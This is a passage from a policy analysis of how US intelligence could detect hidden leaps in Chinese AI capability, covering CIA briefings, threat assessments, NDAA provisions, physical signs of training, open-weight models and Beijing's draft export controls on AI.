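The level of detail in the CIA's briefings matters, because a company told how DeepSeek trains its models is receiving a trade secret, not just a description of a rival country's problems, such as Huawei's chips repeatedly failing in large training runs. In 2014, President Obama banned collecting intelligence to give American companies a commercial advantage, and President Biden repeated the principle in 2022. *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the Post as saying that the briefings "appear to break with" this policy.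 The CIA would not explain how they fit Biden's order. The agency set a precedent in the Cold War when it gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors, but those contractors were building weapons for the government, while AI companies mostly sell to the public.

China's foreign ministry said on 9 December that it was "gravely concerned". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets, much as American officials have long accused China of doing.

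The unit could improve warning if the AI companies also send information back to the CIA, since engineers who train frontier models can judge better than most analysts whether a reported Chinese result is plausible. But the companies gain from alarm about China, as the US Air Force once gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles. Chinese developers who read that the CIA is passing their work to competitors will also guard it more closely.

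### The public threat assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes their joint view of threats to the country each year. In the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the agencies call China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judge that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They attribute China's progress in adopting AI to a large talent pool, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, repeated the main judgement to a House committee on 19 March (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

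The agencies gave AI far more space in their new report than in the two previous years, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But their judgement about China was not new. Their 2025 report also gave the date as 2030, which Beijing had announced as its target in 2017.

The section on AI doesn't estimate how far behind China is or forecast when it might catch up, and it doesn't discuss the chance of a sudden leap. The passage on quantum computing that follows is more useful as a warning because it names a specific danger, a machine that can break current encryption, and treats it as something no country has yet built. The agencies could have named similar thresholds for AI, such as a model that can take over a defended network without help.

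The classified version may well do this, but an annual document is a poor way to warn about AI. The agencies stopped taking in new information for the 2026 edition on 14 March, 24 days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### Who has the job

In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden told the intelligence agencies to review their priorities to better spot foreign spying on American AI and chip companies. The White House called collecting information on such operations a "top-tier intelligence priority". The emphasis was on protecting American technology rather than measuring Chinese models. The memorandum carried out part of an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it may no longer have much force.

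The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 came closer to requiring officials to watch for sudden Chinese advances in AI. Section 1535 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. Its duties include assessing rivals' progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that supported the act's AI provisions. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

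The act does not define AGI. Lawfare notes that the term usually means AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought, and that an earlier draft referred to systems that could match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Without a definition, officials could disagree about whether the same Chinese model counted as progress towards AGI. The focus on AGI may also be too narrow for a defence ministry, since a system that only finds submarines could threaten the US Navy more than a better general-purpose model.

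Some members of Congress want closer monitoring of Chinese AI. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists a proposal to add progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would set up a Pentagon cell to monitor Chinese work on AGI continuously, alongside the Defense Intelligence Agency and others. LawAI, a legal research group, found provisions on rivals' AI capabilities in committee versions of the defense bill. Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December, so none of these measures was law.

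For published models, Remler proposes that the Commerce Department issue a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June 2026 the department had published three, each weeks or months after the model's release and after it had finished its technical work. At least part of the delay was therefore in publishing, and a deadline could fix that part.

Kimi K3 shows how tight a 72-hour deadline would be. British and American testers published their joint study a week after Moonshot released the model, when they could use it only on Moonshot's hosting terms. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, 11 days after the release and eight days after a 72-hour deadline would have passed. The department could reasonably publish a short warning first and a full assessment once it had the weights. But a deadline that starts at release would not cover unreleased models. Remler also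 wants the Energy Department to test Chinese models in secret. That testing would also miss unreleased models unless spies could supply them.

### What a hidden leap would leave behind

To find an unreleased model, analysts have to rely on indirect signs.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | That somebody is assembling a large cluster | Who ends up using the chips, and chips made and sold inside China |
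| Power use | Very large sites | Training that fits in an ordinary data centre |
| Data-centre construction | Location, size and timing, from satellite photographs | Whether the machines train models, serve customers or stand idle |
| Hiring | A new team or speciality | Staff whom an employer quietly reassigns |
| Papers and patents | Methods, and who is working on them | Results that researchers keep to themselves |
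| Released models | What Chinese developers can do at a minimum | Anything better that they keep back |

When scientists stop publishing, it can be a sign of secret military work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If several leading Chinese AI researchers stopped publishing and left their companies at about the same time, American analysts would have reason to look closer. But AI companies also keep results secret for commercial reasons, so a halt in publishing is weaker evidence of military work than it was in wartime physics.

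Physical signs are most useful for detecting very large training runs. DeepSeek's V4 took about 10²⁵ operations to train. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, about 3,700 chips of the H100's class could do that in three months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw about 5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. A run 50 times as large would need about 180,000 chips and 260 megawatts to finish in the same time. That is about 0.05% of the generating capacity China added in 2025, so the run would not stand out in the country's electricity statistics, but a satellite could photograph the substations and cooling equipment.

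The chips would be even harder to hide. Together, 180,000 H100s have nearly half the total processing performance (TPP) of all the 950PRs Huawei planned to make in 2026. China's biggest technology companies are queuing for chips, so somebody would probably notice if that many went missing.

**An algorithmic advance** would be much harder to see, because a better method is hard to observe and also shrinks the physical signs of training. If a Chinese team found a way to train a model with a tenth of the compute, the 260-megawatt run would need only 26 megawatts. The main protection is that such secrets have not lasted long. OpenAI hid how it had trained its o1 reasoning model, which it previewed in September 2024, but DeepSeek published a comparable model and the method behind it four months later. A Chinese secret might get out just as quickly. However, DeepSeek had at least seen that o1 worked,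 whereas nobody would know to look for an advance whose existence was also secret.

**Stolen weights** would leave no signs of training, and the thief would need only a few chips to run the model. Most of the evidence would be in the American victim's computer records, so the government's efforts to protect AI companies also guard against a surprise. A thief who only copied a model would match the victim rather than overtake it, but even matching it would be a leap for China.

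**A model kept for internal use** is the most ordinary possibility. Companies in both countries finish models before they release them, and some never release their best. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models' weights private, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3 Max, though customers can use both over a network. The effect on measurements of China's lag is simple:

true lag = measured lag − Chinese delay + American delay

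Suppose the measured lag is eight months, and that after finishing a model, Chinese companies wait three months to release it and American companies wait two. The true lag is seven months. If Chinese companies started waiting nine months and nothing else changed, the measured lag would rise to 14 months while the true lag stayed at seven. Washington would think its lead had grown by six months, when it only knew less about China's newest models.

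This probably doesn't explain why Chinese models appeared to fall behind in late 2026. Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best models in November, and several companies were openly complaining about a lack of chips. But test scores alone can't rule out this explanation.

### Is a secret state project likely?

Beijing has kept large technical projects quiet before. The prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen was finished in early 2025, but the public did not learn of it until that December, although American intelligence may have known sooner. The government could also pool the chips and engineers now spread across a dozen competing companies, which would give one team far more compute than any Chinese developer has. Outsiders might mistake the resulting shortage at those companies for the one they already have. Beijing could also believe it is responding to an American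 project, because in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

There are also good reasons to doubt that such a project exists. Pooling chips would take them from companies that Beijing is
counting on to spread AI through the economy. Most people with recent experience of training large models work at those companies, and their colleagues would notice if they left. When Chinese officials discussed restricting the country's best models in 2026, they called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which suggests the officials believed those companies had the best models.

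Two founders of Chinese AI companies also sound as if they don't expect China to jump ahead soon. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of American compute and was two years behind (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, had said in January that the gap might not have narrowed at all. Both run companies that want more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, and they might not know about any secret military programme.

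The lack of public evidence for a project is some reassurance, but how much depends on how visible it would be. Let p be the chance an analyst gives to a secret project before looking, and d the chance that the analyst would have seen signs of it if it existed. If the analyst sees nothing, the chance falls to

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Suppose p is 10%. If the analyst would notice a huge cluster 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4%. If the analyst would notice a small team with a new method only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%, so the search does little to rule out such a team. American analysts faced the same problem of negative evidence with Soviet missiles before they had good satellite photographs, but satellites cannot photograph an algorithm. Only a person with inside knowledge or an intercepted message is likely to reveal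 one.

A huge secret laboratory therefore seems unlikely. More plausibly, Chinese security agencies could get early access to a company's unreleased model or retrain a published one on classified data. Either would need few extra chips or people. A hacking unit with an unreleased model could do real damage before anyone outside China knew the model existed.

### What open weights give the analysts

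Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which makes this kind of advantage smaller. Cheung and Wang explain that having the weights lets China's government, banks and armed forces run models offline on sensitive data, without relying on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. American analysts can download the same weights and see exactly what the PLA could start with. They can ask the model anything without the developer knowing, and retrain it to bring out abilities that its safeguards hide. Many models also come with technical reports that give details about the training method and the chips used.

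Most of the capable open-weight models listed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) are Chinese. Outsiders can therefore inspect the best Chinese models much more thoroughly than the best American ones, so US analysts have an easier job assessing Chinese AI than their Chinese counterparts have assessing American AI.

Publishing a model's weights also makes them available to everyone else, so a criminal can download a strong hacking model on the same day as the CIA. Whether the information is worth the danger depends on which threat matters more. Against criminals, Washington would probably be safer if the weights stayed private, because studying a dangerous model doesn't stop anyone from using it. Against the PLA, publication looks better for the United States. The PLA could probably get a Chinese company's model even if it were unpublished, so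 secrecy would deprive the Americans of information without hindering the PLA much.

Washington can influence but not decide whether Chinese companies publish, since the threat of sanctions or a ban gives them less reason to do so.

### What Beijing may close off

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The limits could cover both closed and open-weight models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the talks to growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks, and notes that Washington had just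 put controls on Anthropic's models for a similar reason.

Beijing has strong reasons to keep Chinese AI partly open. Published models attract developers around the world who improve them, and the models also help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products. A Zhipu executive said Americans would not trust the company at all if it weren't open. On 17 July, the day after K3 came out, President Xi urged people to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he called for monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI secure. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that officials could have stopped K3's release and evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

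Some Chinese scholars want to sort models into tiers. Under a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University, companies would register ordinary open-source technology, submit frontier technology to a security review and export controls, and generally not publish technology central to national security. The Commerce Ministry took a similar approach in its draft rules of 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules covered 23 AI technologies but not online access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. Officials evidently expect China to have some such systems worth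 protecting, though the ban doesn't prove that it has them.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Its treatment of new models is less clear, because a model becomes public only when its developer publishes the weights. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, so developers might need a licence before publishing. Public comment closed on 15 November. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights earlier that month, so the draft had not stopped releases by then.

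How much warning Washington would lose depends on how far Beijing goes.

| What Beijing allows | What American analysts could still do |
|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Test and retrain the model privately |
| Foreign use over a network | Test the model, though the developer can watch, block accounts or change the model |
| Use only inside China | Get access secretly, and read Chinese users' reviews and test results |
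| No release | Rely on spies, intercepted messages and physical signs |

If Chinese companies offered their models only over a network instead of publishing the weights, US analysts could still test them, but less well. Limiting a model to users in China would hide it only partly, because a product with millions of customers is not a secret. Analysts would lose much more if companies stopped releasing their best models at all. They would then have no reliable minimum for what China could do, and would be tempted to guess, as they did about Soviet missiles after Sputnik.

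Other ideas from the July talks could cut off less obvious sources of intelligence. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that officials asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. American rules already require those manufacturers to check their customers, so moving the work to China would remove one of the better sources of information about Chinese chip design. Cheung and Wang report that officials also suggested treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Chinese engineers who could be prosecuted for describing a training method would have good reason to avoid conferences like those where the CIA picked up hints about Sputnik.
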